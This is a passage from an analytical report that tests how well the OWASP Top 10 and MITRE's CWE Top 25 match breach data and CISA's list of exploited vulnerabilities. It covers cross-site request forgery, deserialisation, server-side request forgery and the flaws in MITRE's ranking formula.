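Chickowski doesn't define an attack or say how many succeeded, so the 5% to 10% figure can't be checked or converted into coverage of breaches. It also came from a single company's customers. Lietz and Wickett expected each organisation's list to differ according to the attacks on its own applications, so what they offer is more a method for setting priorities than a rival ranking.

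The critics' general advice was also closer to OWASP's than a reader might expect from the headline figure. Lietz named five things for developers to get right: isolating parts of an application, keeping track of assets, logging, authentication and encryption. The 2017 edition of the Top 10 had entries related to the last three. OWASP also interviewed both critics in The OWASP Podcast Series' *Spy vs Spy in Application Security* (2018).

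### How breaches began in 2025

Two large collections of cases allow a more recent comparison. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025.

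| How the attackers got in | Share in Verizon | Share in Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Voice phishing or other live deception | 6% | 11% |
| Third party | 48% (overlaps with the rows above) | 5% |

The reports give similar figures for exploited vulnerabilities but very different ones for third parties. Mandiant counts cases in which an attacker broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another. Verizon also includes breaches that came through a flaw in a vendor's product, and most of the exploited vulnerabilities it records are such flaws. Adding Verizon's 48% and 31% would therefore count many breaches twice.

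The share of breaches attributed to stolen credentials depends on which stage of an attack analysts count. Verizon's figure for breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% in a year, partly because Verizon had begun to count pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win a victim's trust, as a separate way in. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16%. Credential abuse appeared at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method of entry in the report. As with exposed data in Snyk's study, a problem can be common in breaches without being how they began.

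The rise in exploited vulnerabilities in Verizon's data, from 20% to 31%, may also be partly due to a change in the sample. Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity. A campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to the total. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware groups also repost old breaches and invent new ones to boost their reputations.

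For several years, the leading cause of breaches differed between Mandiant's and Verizon's records. Exploits have ranked first in Mandiant's investigations for six years running, but Verizon reports in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that exploitation overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history. During the years when the records differed, a list that ranked authentication above every software flaw would have matched Verizon's record better than Mandiant's.

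### What the 2021 and 2025 editions can represent

The 2021 edition was current for almost all of this period. The 2025 edition was released on 31 December 2025, according to the programming podcast Talk Python. The breaches can therefore be used to test the 2021 edition's predictions, but only to check whether the 2025 edition describes the recent past.

#### Exploited vulnerabilities

Both editions do well on the three vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025. All three affected web application servers that companies had exposed to the internet:

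- The flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, let an attacker without an account upload files. It was a failure of authorisation, which belongs under broken access control, first in both editions.
- The flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and other operations, was a failure of authentication, seventh in both.
- The flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a system for sharing documents, involved deserialising untrusted data, which OWASP places under software and data integrity failures, eighth in both.

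These categories would have been useful to the developers at SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. They were less useful to the customers who were breached, because those customers hadn't written the code. For a customer, the closest match is the entry on vulnerable components, and its usefulness depends on whether a fix is available before the attack. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before SAP had issued a fix. Mandiant and its colleagues at Google tracked six more groups that exploited it afterwards, and an up-to-date system would have been protected against those.

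Attackers still exploit many old flaws. Verizon found that 80% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue that attackers were exploiting almost every day had entered the CVE catalogue before 2024. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities that scanners found on their systems in 2025. These figures support including an entry for components in the Top 10, but they don't show where it should rank.

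Other exploited vulnerabilities involve weaknesses missing from the web list. Among the organisations whose scanning data Verizon examined, 89% had at least one KEV vulnerability caused by a memory error, such as a program reading or writing beyond its allotted memory. Verizon measured how many organisations had these flaws, not how many attackers broke in through them. OWASP removed buffer overflows, a well-known type of memory error, in 2007, and neither recent edition has a category for memory errors. A company using the web list would therefore come across these flaws only indirectly, in components that need updating.

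The breach reports, in turn, tend to miss flaws in custom web applications, which the Top 10 is meant to help developers avoid. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, which flaws in a company's own website usually lack. It lists SQL injection separately, among a few less common ways for attackers to get in, such as brute-force password guessing. The 32% figure for exploits is therefore a poor measure of how often attackers use flaws in custom web applications.

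#### Misconfiguration

Security misconfiguration caused ten of the 50 breaches in Snyk's study and rose to second on the 2025 list, but it has no row in the table above. Verizon treats a misconfiguration by staff as an error, and its figures for how attackers got in leave out breaches that began with errors or misuse. It counts such mistakes under miscellaneous errors, a broader group that made up 8% of breaches in its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). A serious breach through an open database, the kind Snyk found ten times, could therefore leave the 31% figure for exploitation unchanged.

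#### Stolen credentials and phishing

The two editions only partly cover stolen credentials. Their entry on authentication failures includes applications that accept weak passwords, let attackers try thousands of stolen ones, or don't require a second proof of identity. Fixing these problems makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't stop malware from taking it from an employee's laptop.

SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) highlights Verizon's finding that the use of stolen credentials was the most common action in basic web application attacks. SpyCloud sells a service based on recovered stolen passwords, so it has reason to stress the point, but the finding is Verizon's. It seems to conflict with authentication's seventh place in both editions of the OWASP Top 10. OWASP may still be right that login flaws have become less common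 in applications, since an attacker with a valid password can often log in without exploiting a flaw.

Neither edition has a category for phishing or for attackers who phone a help desk and persuade someone to reset a password. Together these methods started 22% of the breaches in Verizon's figures and 17% in Mandiant's. Leaving them out is reasonable for a list aimed at web developers, but a company that uses the list to plan its whole security budget would miss them.

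#### Third parties

The 2025 edition covers more third-party failures than the 2021 edition. It replaces the entry for vulnerable and outdated components with one for software supply chain failures, which also includes cases where attackers tamper with a supplier's software before customers install it.

Many third-party breaches still fall outside the web Top 10. Verizon's count includes breaches involving vendors that store a customer's data or connect to its network. In one campaign, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift application. These tokens let one program into another without a password, and the attackers used them to take customers' data from Salesforce. They didn't need a flaw in a customer's own web application. Verizon traces many such incidents in cloud services to missing login protections or excessive permissions. OWASP's categories name these problems, but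 the people who need to fix them may be administrators or employees of another company, not the developers reading the list.

#### Limits on coverage

Mandiant's figures give a rough upper limit of 59% on the list's coverage, if every exploit, stolen credential, third-party compromise and miscellaneous case counts as a match. The other 41% of cases involved deception, insiders, websites that infect their visitors, or one group using a foothold that another had established. Exploits alone make up 32%, and some of those involve weaknesses that the list doesn't name.

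In 10% of cases, the attackers used access that another group had already gained, and the label for these cases doesn't show how the first group got in. The two groups may be hard to tell apart. Security Point Break (2026) reports Mandiant's finding that the median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 59% limit isn't directly comparable with the 70% from Snyk's study, which covered only very large data thefts and sorted them by hand. These reports also don't allow a new rank correlation to compare with the 0.18, because neither sorts its breaches by weakness.

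The figures also differ sharply by type of system. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant found voice phishing was the most common way into cloud services, at 23% of intrusions, followed by third-party compromise at 17% and stolen credentials at 16%. Exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 6%, compared with 32% across all systems, so a company that keeps most of its data in cloud services would get much less protection from fixing software flaws than the overall figure implies.

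## Entries added on practitioners' judgement, and what happened next

Test results and breach reports describe the past, so OWASP also lets practitioners add entries that the data do not yet support. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), said the rise of misconfiguration and supply chain failures in the 2025 edition "validates the methodology", because they were "emerging threats that traditional testing couldn’t fully capture".

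Some of the older picks have been on the list long enough to test that claim. The editors chose cross-site request forgery in 2007 and vulnerable components in 2013. Survey respondents chose insecure deserialisation and insufficient logging in 2017, and server-side request forgery in 2021. A pick counts here as foresight if it came before the attacks that made the weakness notorious and attackers later used the weakness.

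KEV is the best public record for this, but its dates need care. CISA started the catalogue in November 2021, when all five entries were already on the web list. Tod Beardsley, who used to run KEV at CISA, writes in *KEVology* that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, a workable fix, evidence of exploitation and some relevance to US federal interests. A listing can therefore come years after the first attack. The disclosure date is often a better guide to timing, though still a rough one.

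Three of the five entries match a single CWE weakness. The table compares each one's MITRE rank, based on the number and severity of its disclosed flaws, with the number of those flaws that CISA listed as exploited. The ranks and counts come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*.

| Weakness | Joined the web Top 10 | MITRE's rank among disclosed flaws, 2025 | Flaws in KEV |
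|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | 2007 | 3 | 0 |
| Insecure deserialisation | 2017 | 15 | 11 |
| Server-side request forgery | 2021 | 22 | 0 |

The counts cover only flaws disclosed between June 2024 and June 2025. KEV contained 182 of these by January 2026, according to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026).

### Cross-site request forgery

OWASP ranked cross-site request forgery fifth in its 2007 list, although it ranked 36th in MITRE's data. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007) argued that applications "should start protection efforts today", especially those handling valuable or sensitive data.

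Their case rested on how browsers work. Once a user has logged in to a site, the browser attaches the user's session cookie to every request it sends there, even requests triggered by a page on another site. An attacker's page can include an "image" whose address is an instruction to the victim's bank to transfer money. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the cookie too, and the bank receives what looks like a valid order. OWASP warned in *Top 10 2007-Cross Site Request Forgery* (2007) that all web application frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, were vulnerable. Few scanners could detect the flaw, which would help explain its low rank in the data.

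OWASP already had a few examples. It cited the Samy worm, which spread through MySpace in 2005, and a 2006 demonstration by Jeremiah Grossman that a web page could change the settings on a visitor's home router.

The entry was an excellent forecast of what researchers would find. Request forgery has gone from 36th to third in MITRE's rankings, although the newer ranking also takes severity into account. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links 14,242 vulnerabilities to request forgery.

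However, none of the 182 exploited flaws in MITRE's count or the 50 breaches Snyk classified involved request forgery. A rare exception was added to KEV in July 2026. Paganini (2026) explains in *U.S. CISA adds a Cisco IOS flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that an attacker could trick a logged-in administrator of an old Cisco router into running commands on it. Grossman had demonstrated a similar attack twenty years earlier. The flaw's identifier, GCVE's *CVE-2008-4128*, dates from 2008, the year after OWASP's warning.

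The zero may be misleading. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) notes that the victim usually receives the malicious link outside the targeted network and then sends a well-formed, authorised request, so traffic monitoring may miss the attack. KEV also leaves out flaws in a single company's website, such as those exploited in the MySpace attack.

#### Did defences make it fade?

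OWASP dropped request forgery from its list in 2017, when testers found it in only 5% of applications, and noted that many frameworks now included defences. The usual defence is a random token that the site places in each form and checks when the form is submitted. A forged request lacks the token because the attacker doesn't know it and the browser doesn't add it automatically.

This explanation is plausible. In 2007 every framework was vulnerable, and by 2017 many had protection built in. But OWASP had no incidence figure from 2007 to compare with the 5%, and the explanation makes several claims that need different evidence:

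- To show that the defences reduced the flaw, testers could compare applications built on one framework before and after its developers turned protection on by default. Applications on frameworks without that change would serve as a control.
- To show that the Top 10 prompted the defences, someone would have to find framework developers citing it in their release notes or design discussions.
- To show that the defences stopped attacks, defenders would need logs of forged requests that failed because the token was missing.

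Defences alone probably don't explain the lack of recorded attacks, because thousands of products had disclosed request forgery flaws, which gave attackers plenty of unprotected targets. Attackers may have preferred flaws that don't require a logged-in victim to open a page. The 2007 entry seems to have been a false alarm about exploitation, though some attacks may have gone undetected.

### Insecure deserialisation

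Deserialisation rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, which is dangerous if an attacker can alter that data. In one of OWASP's examples, a forum keeps each user's role in a cookie. An attacker changes "user" to "admin", and the forum rebuilds the attacker's account with administrator privileges. In worse cases, rebuilding the object runs the attacker's code on the server.

OWASP ranked insecure deserialization eighth, acknowledging that the entry was based on a survey and "not on quantifiable data", and expected more data as tools improved. It rated the potential damage as severe but exploitation as difficult, because ready-made exploits rarely worked without changes. The entry's references included no breach, but they did include conference talks from 2015 and 2016, one of them called "Surviving the Java Deserialization Apocalypse", which show that specialists had been worried about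 the problem for at least two years before OWASP listed it.

Attackers have since exploited deserialisation flaws heavily. KEV includes one from 2018 in Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software. The SharePoint flaw that Mandiant often saw exploited in 2025 is another. CISA listed it on a Sunday and gave federal agencies one day to act. Beardsley found no other weekend listing between a 2024 analysis of the catalogue and January 2026. In September 2025, CISA issued an alert for a deserialisation flaw in GoAnywhere, a file transfer product, according to CVEFeed's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)*. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, followed in December. It let attackers run code on a server with a single crafted request, and SOCRadar, a security company, lists its severity as 10, the maximum.

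The counts are consistent from year to year. Cyble (2024), another security company, found deserialisation in 11 of the 185 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2024. For 2025, Cyble found it in 14 of 245. It was the second most common weakness in both years. MITRE's scoring ranks it fifth among exploited weaknesses, and MITRE (2024) also ranked it fifth a year earlier. GCVE's *CWE-502* links 5,807 disclosed vulnerabilities to deserialisation, less than half the number for request forgery.

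In the same edition, OWASP added XML external entities, a flaw that lets a crafted document make a program disclose internal files, mainly because code-scanning tools kept finding it. OWASP ranked it fourth, four places above deserialisation, which it had added on practitioners' judgement. XML external entities appears in neither MITRE's 2025 Top 25 nor the ten most exploited weaknesses in its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026).

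Deserialisation is the clearest case of foresight among the five. But KEV can't show how often attackers were already exploiting such flaws before 2017, so the survey may have reflected attacks that were under way but not yet widely known. The editors also seem to have overestimated how much the difficulty of exploitation would deter attackers. In 2021 OWASP merged deserialisation into software and data integrity failures, where it has stayed.

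### Insufficient logging and monitoring

OWASP called the exploitation of poor logging "the bedrock of nearly every major incident". It noted that in 2016 organisations took an average of 191 days to identify a breach, and described a large US retailer whose malware-analysis system had raised warnings for some time before an outside bank noticed fraudulent card payments.

These examples support a weaker claim than OWASP's. The retailer's system had detected suspicious software, but nobody responded, so better logs alone would not have helped. The 191-day average shows that detection was slow, but not how much of the delay came from missing logs.

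KEV can't settle the question, because missing logs don't let an attacker in and a company's failure to monitor its own systems doesn't get a CVE identifier. Snyk's count of root causes has a similar limit, since poor logging could have made all 50 breaches worse without being counted as a root cause.

A fair test would compare breaches that began the same way at organisations with and without working alerts, and measure how long the attackers stayed and how much they took. Even then, organisations with the worst logs would be least likely to discover a breach, so the most serious cases might be missing from the sample.

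OWASP ranked logging failures ninth in both 2021 and 2025. The entry may well deserve that place, but existing records can't be used to test whether it does. OWASP also expects these failures always to be under-represented in test data, so it is unlikely ever to remove the entry because of low numbers.

### Server-side request forgery

Server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests for an attacker, is useful because the server often sits inside a company's network and can reach systems that outsiders can't. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Capability Group* describes a flaw in VMware's vCenter that let attackers scan a company's internal network, and one in another VMware product that could expose administrators' passwords.

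Survey respondents ranked it first in 2021, and OWASP placed it tenth in the edition it released that September. By October 2026, SOCRadar's *SSRF vulnerabilities* listed 22 such flaws in KEV, ten of them linked to ransomware. Sorting the 22 by the year of their disclosure gives a better idea of the timing:

| Year of disclosure | Flaws later listed in KEV |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | 3 |
| 2021, before the new edition | 9 |
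| 2021, after the new edition | 2 |
| 2022 to 2025 | 4 |
| January to September 2026 | 4 |

Half of the flaws date from 2021, and most of those became public before OWASP published the list. Two were in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, and another was in Accellion's file transfer product. The entry therefore coincided with a wave of serious flaws. Respondents who voted before February 2021 would have shown foresight, but anyone who voted that summer could have been reacting to the news.

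Attackers continued to exploit the weakness. Later cases include another Exchange flaw in 2022 and one in Ivanti's remote-access products in January 2024, which CISA gave agencies only two days to deal with. In July 2026 SonicWall warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw of this kind in its remote-access devices, according to The Hacker News' *SSRF*. The entry therefore described a real threat, but practitioners probably added it in response to attacks that had already happened.

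As the table also shows, MITRE counted none of the 22 flaws because none was disclosed between June 2024 and June 2025, the period its data covered. A different twelve-month window would have given a different impression, and the zero for cross-site request forgery may also depend on the window.

In 2025 OWASP moved server-side request forgery into the broken access control category. Until then, one new exploited case had been appearing each year. Four more appeared in the first nine months of 2026, but this may not mean that attackers had become more interested in it, because many more flaws of every kind were disclosed that year.

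### From vulnerable components to the supply chain

The 2010 edition treated outdated components as part of configuration. OWASP's editors gave them a separate entry in 2013, in ninth place, and events soon supported the decision. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library used by a large share of the internet, was fixed in April 2014. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in Struts, a framework for Java applications. Log4Shell, which followed in late 2021, was a flaw in a common logging library that Beardsley counts among those present in hundreds or thousands of products.

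The 2013 entry came before all three, so adding it can fairly be called foresight, though its rank showed much less. In 2017 OWASP wrote that some of the largest breaches to date had relied on known flaws in components and that "perhaps this risk should be at the top of the list". Despite those breaches, it rated the technical impact as only moderate, which left the entry ninth. The ratings were 2 for exploitability, 3 for prevalence, 2 for detectability and 2 for impact, giving a score of (2 + 3 + 2)/3 × 2, or about 4.7. A severe impact rating would have raised the score to 7, level with the entry in fourth place.

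KEV entries can't be sensibly counted for this category because it doesn't name a type of flaw. OWASP's 2017 definition included operating systems, web servers, databases and libraries, so most of the 1,488 flaws in KEV in January 2026 could qualify. Counting only flaws in shared libraries would give a much smaller number. The broad definition makes the category useful as advice to install updates, but hard to disprove as a prediction.

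Jscrambler's *OWASP's Biggest Signal in Years* describes the earlier versions as being about hygiene, meaning companies should know what software they run and keep it up to date. The new 2025 entry also covers tampering, which can turn an update into the means of infection, so prompt updating may make matters worse.

Supply chain attacks were already well known by 2025, so "emerging" describes them poorly. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to network-management software. Secure Code Warrior (2025), a training company, also points to two attacks from 2025, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and Shai-Hulud, a worm that copied itself through a public library of JavaScript code. Half of the survey's respondents ranked supply chain failures first, but by then they had five years of news coverage to draw on.

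The 2021 edition already covered unverified updates in its category for software and data integrity failures. That edition came out about nine months after SolarWinds, while the supply chain entry came almost five years after the attack. Either way, the expansion was a reaction to known attacks. It may still prove to be good advice, but the 2025 edition is too recent to test as a forecast.

### How little five cases can prove

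If we leave out logging and judge components by their 2013 entry, two of the four testable picks showed foresight. If these four were a random sample of expert picks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. That is too wide to tell whether experts are nearly always right, nearly always wrong or somewhere in between.

These cases are not a random sample either, and the verdicts depend on definitions. Server-side request forgery counts as a success if all that matters is whether attackers used the weakness after it joined the list. If KEV misses most cross-site request forgery, that entry can't be tested.

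There is even less evidence about surveys in particular. OWASP's editors chose cross-site request forgery and vulnerable components themselves, so only deserialisation and server-side request forgery reflect the judgement of survey respondents. One of those two entries appears to have anticipated exploitation, and the other was probably a reaction to it.

A stronger test would include the candidates that respondents rejected. Without them, researchers can't tell whether respondents chose well or whether most plausible weaknesses are eventually used in an attack. If OWASP published every survey's full ranking with the voting dates, researchers could check four years later whether attackers had used the highest-ranked candidates more than the rest.

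## The CWE Top 25 compared with exploited weaknesses

MITRE ranks weaknesses in its CWE Top 25 with a formula, while OWASP uses a survey. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) describes a shift from expert judgment to data-driven analysis in how MITRE sets priorities. The Top 25 is easier to compare with KEV than the OWASP list is, because it covers all kinds of software, not only web applications, and mostly ranks individual weaknesses instead of broad categories.

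The formula for the CWE Top 25 uses no information about exploitation. Yet when CISA and MITRE released the 2025 edition, CISA said in its notice that the list identified the most critical weaknesses "adversaries exploit".

### The formula

For each weakness, MITRE counts the CVE records that involve it and averages their CVSS severity scores. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) then rescales both figures and multiplies them:

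- frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)
- severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)
- score = frequency × severity × 100

MITRE's *2022 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* lists 1,263 records for SQL injection, with an average severity of 8.66. The most common weakness, cross-site scripting, had 4,740 records, and the rarest had one. Using 2.1 and 10 as the minimum and maximum CVSS severities reproduces the published Top 25 scores. SQL injection's normalized frequency was therefore 1,262/4,739, or 0.266, and its normalized severity was (8.66 − 2.1)/(10 − 2.1), or 0.830. Multiplying the two together and then by 100 gives a score of 22.1, which ranked SQL injection third.

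Cross-site scripting came second with a score of 46, although its average severity of 5.73 was the lowest of the 40 weaknesses for which MITRE published scores. Its frequency was automatically 1 because it was the most common weakness. SQL injection would have scored only 26.6 even if every SQL injection flaw had the maximum severity of 10.

### Frequency outweighs severity

Galhardo, Mell and colleagues showed that this problem affects the whole list in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2020). They applied MITRE's formula to 17,308 CVE entries from 2019, covering 124 weaknesses, and produced top lists of every possible length. They made the same lists using frequency alone and severity alone. The formula's list never differed from the frequency list by more than three entries, but differed from the severity list by as many as 23. At a length of 20, the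 formula's list consisted of exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses, which included only one of the ten most severe.

Frequency determines most of the ranking, even though the formula appears to give frequency and severity equal weight. The formula multiplies the two, and frequency varies much more. Among the 25 weaknesses on the 2022 list, the highest rescaled frequency is about 25 times the lowest, while the highest rescaled severity is only 1.8 times the lowest. Galhardo and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between the formula's scores and frequency, and of no more than 0.25 between the scores and severity.

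They proposed taking the logarithm of the frequency twice, which greatly reduces the gap between common and very common weaknesses. They also rescaled severity using the lowest and highest average scores for weaknesses, not the lowest and highest scores for single flaws. With these changes, and with records for narrow weaknesses also counted under their broader parents, SQL injection ranked first among the more specific weaknesses. Deserialisation, 23rd on MITRE's 2019 list, ranked second, and cross-site scripting dropped out of the top 20.

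Galhardo and colleagues did not test the revised list against attacks, but KEV data allow a small test. Thirteen weaknesses appear on both their list of specific weaknesses and MITRE's 2019 list, and have published KEV counts for flaws with 2020 and 2021 identifiers. For those thirteen, the rank correlation with the later KEV counts is 0.44 for the revised order and 0.14 for MITRE's. This favours the revision, but with so few weaknesses even 0.44 could be due to chance.

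In its *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021), MITRE acknowledged that the criticism seemed to apply to that year's list and promised to investigate other formulas. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) reports that an experimental version of the revised formula moved several weaknesses down by more than ten places. MITRE wanted more analysis before publishing the full results, and it still used the original formula in 2025.

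MITRE argues that a weakness shouldn't be on the list if developers rarely introduce it. Valuing frequency suits a list meant to improve coding, but it doesn't help developers decide which of two common mistakes to prioritize when attackers exploit only one.

Counting CVE records also gives coding mistakes more weight than design flaws. One application can contain many cross-site scripting flaws, each with its own record, but only one weak login system that exposes the whole application. MITRE has suggested measuring the share of products with at least one instance of a weakness, much as OWASP does with tested applications.

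### The 2025 data and the change in mapping

MITRE based the 2025 edition on 39,080 CVE records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. Automated checks flagged 9,468 of them because their weakness types seemed too abstract or didn't match the descriptions. MITRE asked the 281 organisations that had published these records to review them, and offered suggestions from a large language model. It received answers on 2,459 records, about a quarter of those flagged, and reviewed some of the others itself.

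MITRE also stopped converting every record to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. Previously, if a record's weakness was not in that set, MITRE counted it under the nearest broader weakness, or left the record out if there was none. A heap-based buffer overflow, for example, counted as an out-of-bounds write. In 2025 MITRE kept the more specific type, so heap-based overflows entered the list at 16th.

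This change moved some weaknesses a long way. Improper privilege management fell from 15th in 2024 to 29th in MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025), which lists the weaknesses that just missed the Top 25. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), it had 219 records under the new system but would have had 633 if MITRE had still included those for its narrower types. That would probably have kept it in the Top 25, so its fall is not evidence that developers got better at managing privileges.

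The mapping also involves judgement. MITRE acknowledged in 2021 that its own analysts sometimes chose different weaknesses for the same record, especially when the description was vague.

### The Top 25 beside the exploited flaws

For its 2025 ranking of exploited weaknesses, MITRE applied the same formula to the 182 records in the dataset that were also in KEV. It used the detailed weakness types for both rankings, so the two are directly comparable. The table shows the ten weaknesses in the exploited ranking, followed by the other four from the main list's top ten.

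| Weakness | Place in Top 25 | Place among exploited weaknesses | Flaws in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection (running commands on the host system) | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Use after free (using memory already released) | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 4 | 11 |
| Deserialisation of untrusted data | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
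| Code injection | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Authentication bypass by another route | 33 (outside) | 8 | 6 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | below 10 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | none recorded | 0 |
| Missing authorisation | 4 | none recorded | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 8 | below 10 | 3 |

The CWE Top 25 matches the exploited weaknesses well. It includes nine of the ten, with six in its first ten places. Three of the ten are memory errors, which the Top 25 includes but the web list has no category for.

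The order of the list is much less useful. The rank correlation between a weakness's place in the Top 25 and its number of KEV flaws is 0.33, just below the roughly 0.34 at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a list of 25. Adding the 15 weaknesses that just missed the list raises the correlation to 0.48, well above what chance would usually produce. The formula is therefore better at separating heavily exploited weaknesses from rarely exploited ones across a long list than at ordering those near the top.

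Someone who worked on only the first five entries would cover 23 KEV listings, slightly fewer than the 25 expected from five entries chosen at random from the Top 25, and far fewer than the 68 covered by the five most exploited. The first ten entries cover 77 listings, compared with about 49 for a random ten and 102 for the ten most exploited. A flaw mapped to two weaknesses is counted under both, so these totals can exceed the number of separate flaws.

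Nine weaknesses appear on both of MITRE's rankings, but there is almost no agreement in how the two rankings order them (the correlation is −0.03). All nine are heavily exploited, which makes agreement harder to find. Removing cross-site scripting raises the correlation to 0.38 for the other eight.

#### Cross-site scripting and OS command injection

Cross-site scripting ranks first on the main list and tenth among the exploited weaknesses, while OS command injection ranks ninth on the main list and first among the exploited weaknesses. In the 2022 figures, KEV contained two of the 4,740 cross-site scripting flaws (about one in 2,400) and 32 of the 999 OS command injection flaws (about one in 31). An OS command injection flaw was about 76 times as likely to be in KEV as a cross-site scripting flaw.

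MITRE suggests several possible reasons for such gaps. Some weaknesses are disclosed more often because scanning tools find them easily. Some weaknesses are easier to exploit or give attackers something more valuable, such as the ability to run code. OS command injection lets attackers run code on the affected machine, whereas cross-site scripting usually reaches only another user's browser.

MITRE warns that attacks involving authentication or authorisation can be hard to detect unless security tools have been trained on the particular application. That may help explain why missing authorisation, fourth on the main list, has no KEV entries. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because missing authentication has 11 entries even though attacks on it are similarly hard to detect.

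#### How much one record can matter

Small changes in the KEV data can greatly change the ranking of exploited weaknesses. MITRE warns that a difference of one record can change the order below tenth place. It published only the first ten because the weakness in 11th place had only four records.

Severity also affects the ranking more in this smaller dataset, because the counts vary much less. Cross-site scripting had seven exploited flaws, but MITRE ranked it below two weaknesses with six each. Its rise from 21st among exploited weaknesses in 2024 to tenth in 2025 is weak evidence that attackers had become more interested in it.

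### Testing the 2022 list as a forecast

The data behind the 2025 list included the 182 exploited flaws, so comparing the two shows only how well the list describes exploitation that had already happened. MITRE's 2022 list is a fairer test of prediction because it came out about two years before the first of those flaws became public.

Of the 25 weaknesses on the 2022 list, 24 have published KEV counts for 2025. The rank correlation between their 2022 positions and those counts is 0.53, which is clearly better than chance and higher than the 0.33 for the 2025 list. The 2025 list's correlation is lower partly because cross-site request forgery rose from ninth to third and missing authorisation from 16th to fourth, although neither had any exploited flaws in the 2025 counts.

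The 2022 edition also gave the number of KEV flaws for each weakness, which offers a rival way to forecast. Ranking the same 24 weaknesses by those counts gives a correlation of 0.61 with the 2025 counts. The difference between 0.61 and 0.53 is too small to mean much, but the two methods produce very different priorities at the top:

| Five weaknesses chosen in 2022 | KEV listings in the 2025 data |
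|---|---|
| First five in the Top 25 | 28 |
| Five with the most KEV flaws | 58 |
| Five chosen at random (average) | 24 |
| Best possible five | 68 |

The first five entries on the Top 25 did little better than a random choice. The five with the most KEV flaws did far better, mainly because they included OS command injection, use after free and path traversal instead of cross-site scripting, SQL injection and out-of-bounds reads. Both groups included out-of-bounds writes and improper input validation.

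This comparison favours KEV to some extent, because if CISA tends to miss attacks on one weakness in both periods, the earlier KEV count will seem to predict the later one. The change in mapping also makes the two sets of counts less comparable. Still, anyone could have made the KEV-based selection in 2022 from figures that MITRE printed beside its own ranking.

### The probability that attackers exploit a weakness

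Mell and colleagues tried another way to measure exploitation by weakness, combining the EPSS probabilities for individual vulnerabilities. If p₁ is the chance that attackers will exploit the first vulnerability of a given type in the next 30 days, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on, the chance that they will exploit at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one vulnerability is not exploited. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that none is exploited, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one is.

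The researchers calculated this probability for 130 weaknesses over 151 weeks between April 2021 and March 2024. Only ten weaknesses had a probability of 1.00 throughout, although the researchers had expected attackers to exploit every type in every 30-day window. Another 56 stayed at 0.90 or above, 63 were below 0.90 for at least part of the period, and one never rose above 0.10.

"Always exploited" means that the model gave a probability of 1.00 every week, not that anyone observed an attack every week. Cross-site scripting and OS command injection are both among the ten, despite the large gap between them in KEV. SQL injection isn't among the ten. Some of the ten overlap, because Mell and colleagues counted each vulnerability under both its specific type and any broader type above it.

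The method also treats attacks on different vulnerabilities as independent. Suppose two vulnerabilities each have a 50% chance of exploitation, but attackers always use them together. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 50%, but the formula gives 75%. Attackers sometimes combine vulnerabilities in one campaign, so the results may be too high for weaknesses whose vulnerabilities are often exploited together.

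#### Why large categories reach 100%

If a weakness has enough vulnerabilities, at least one is likely to be exploited, even if each has only a small chance. The table uses an assumed 1% chance for every vulnerability.

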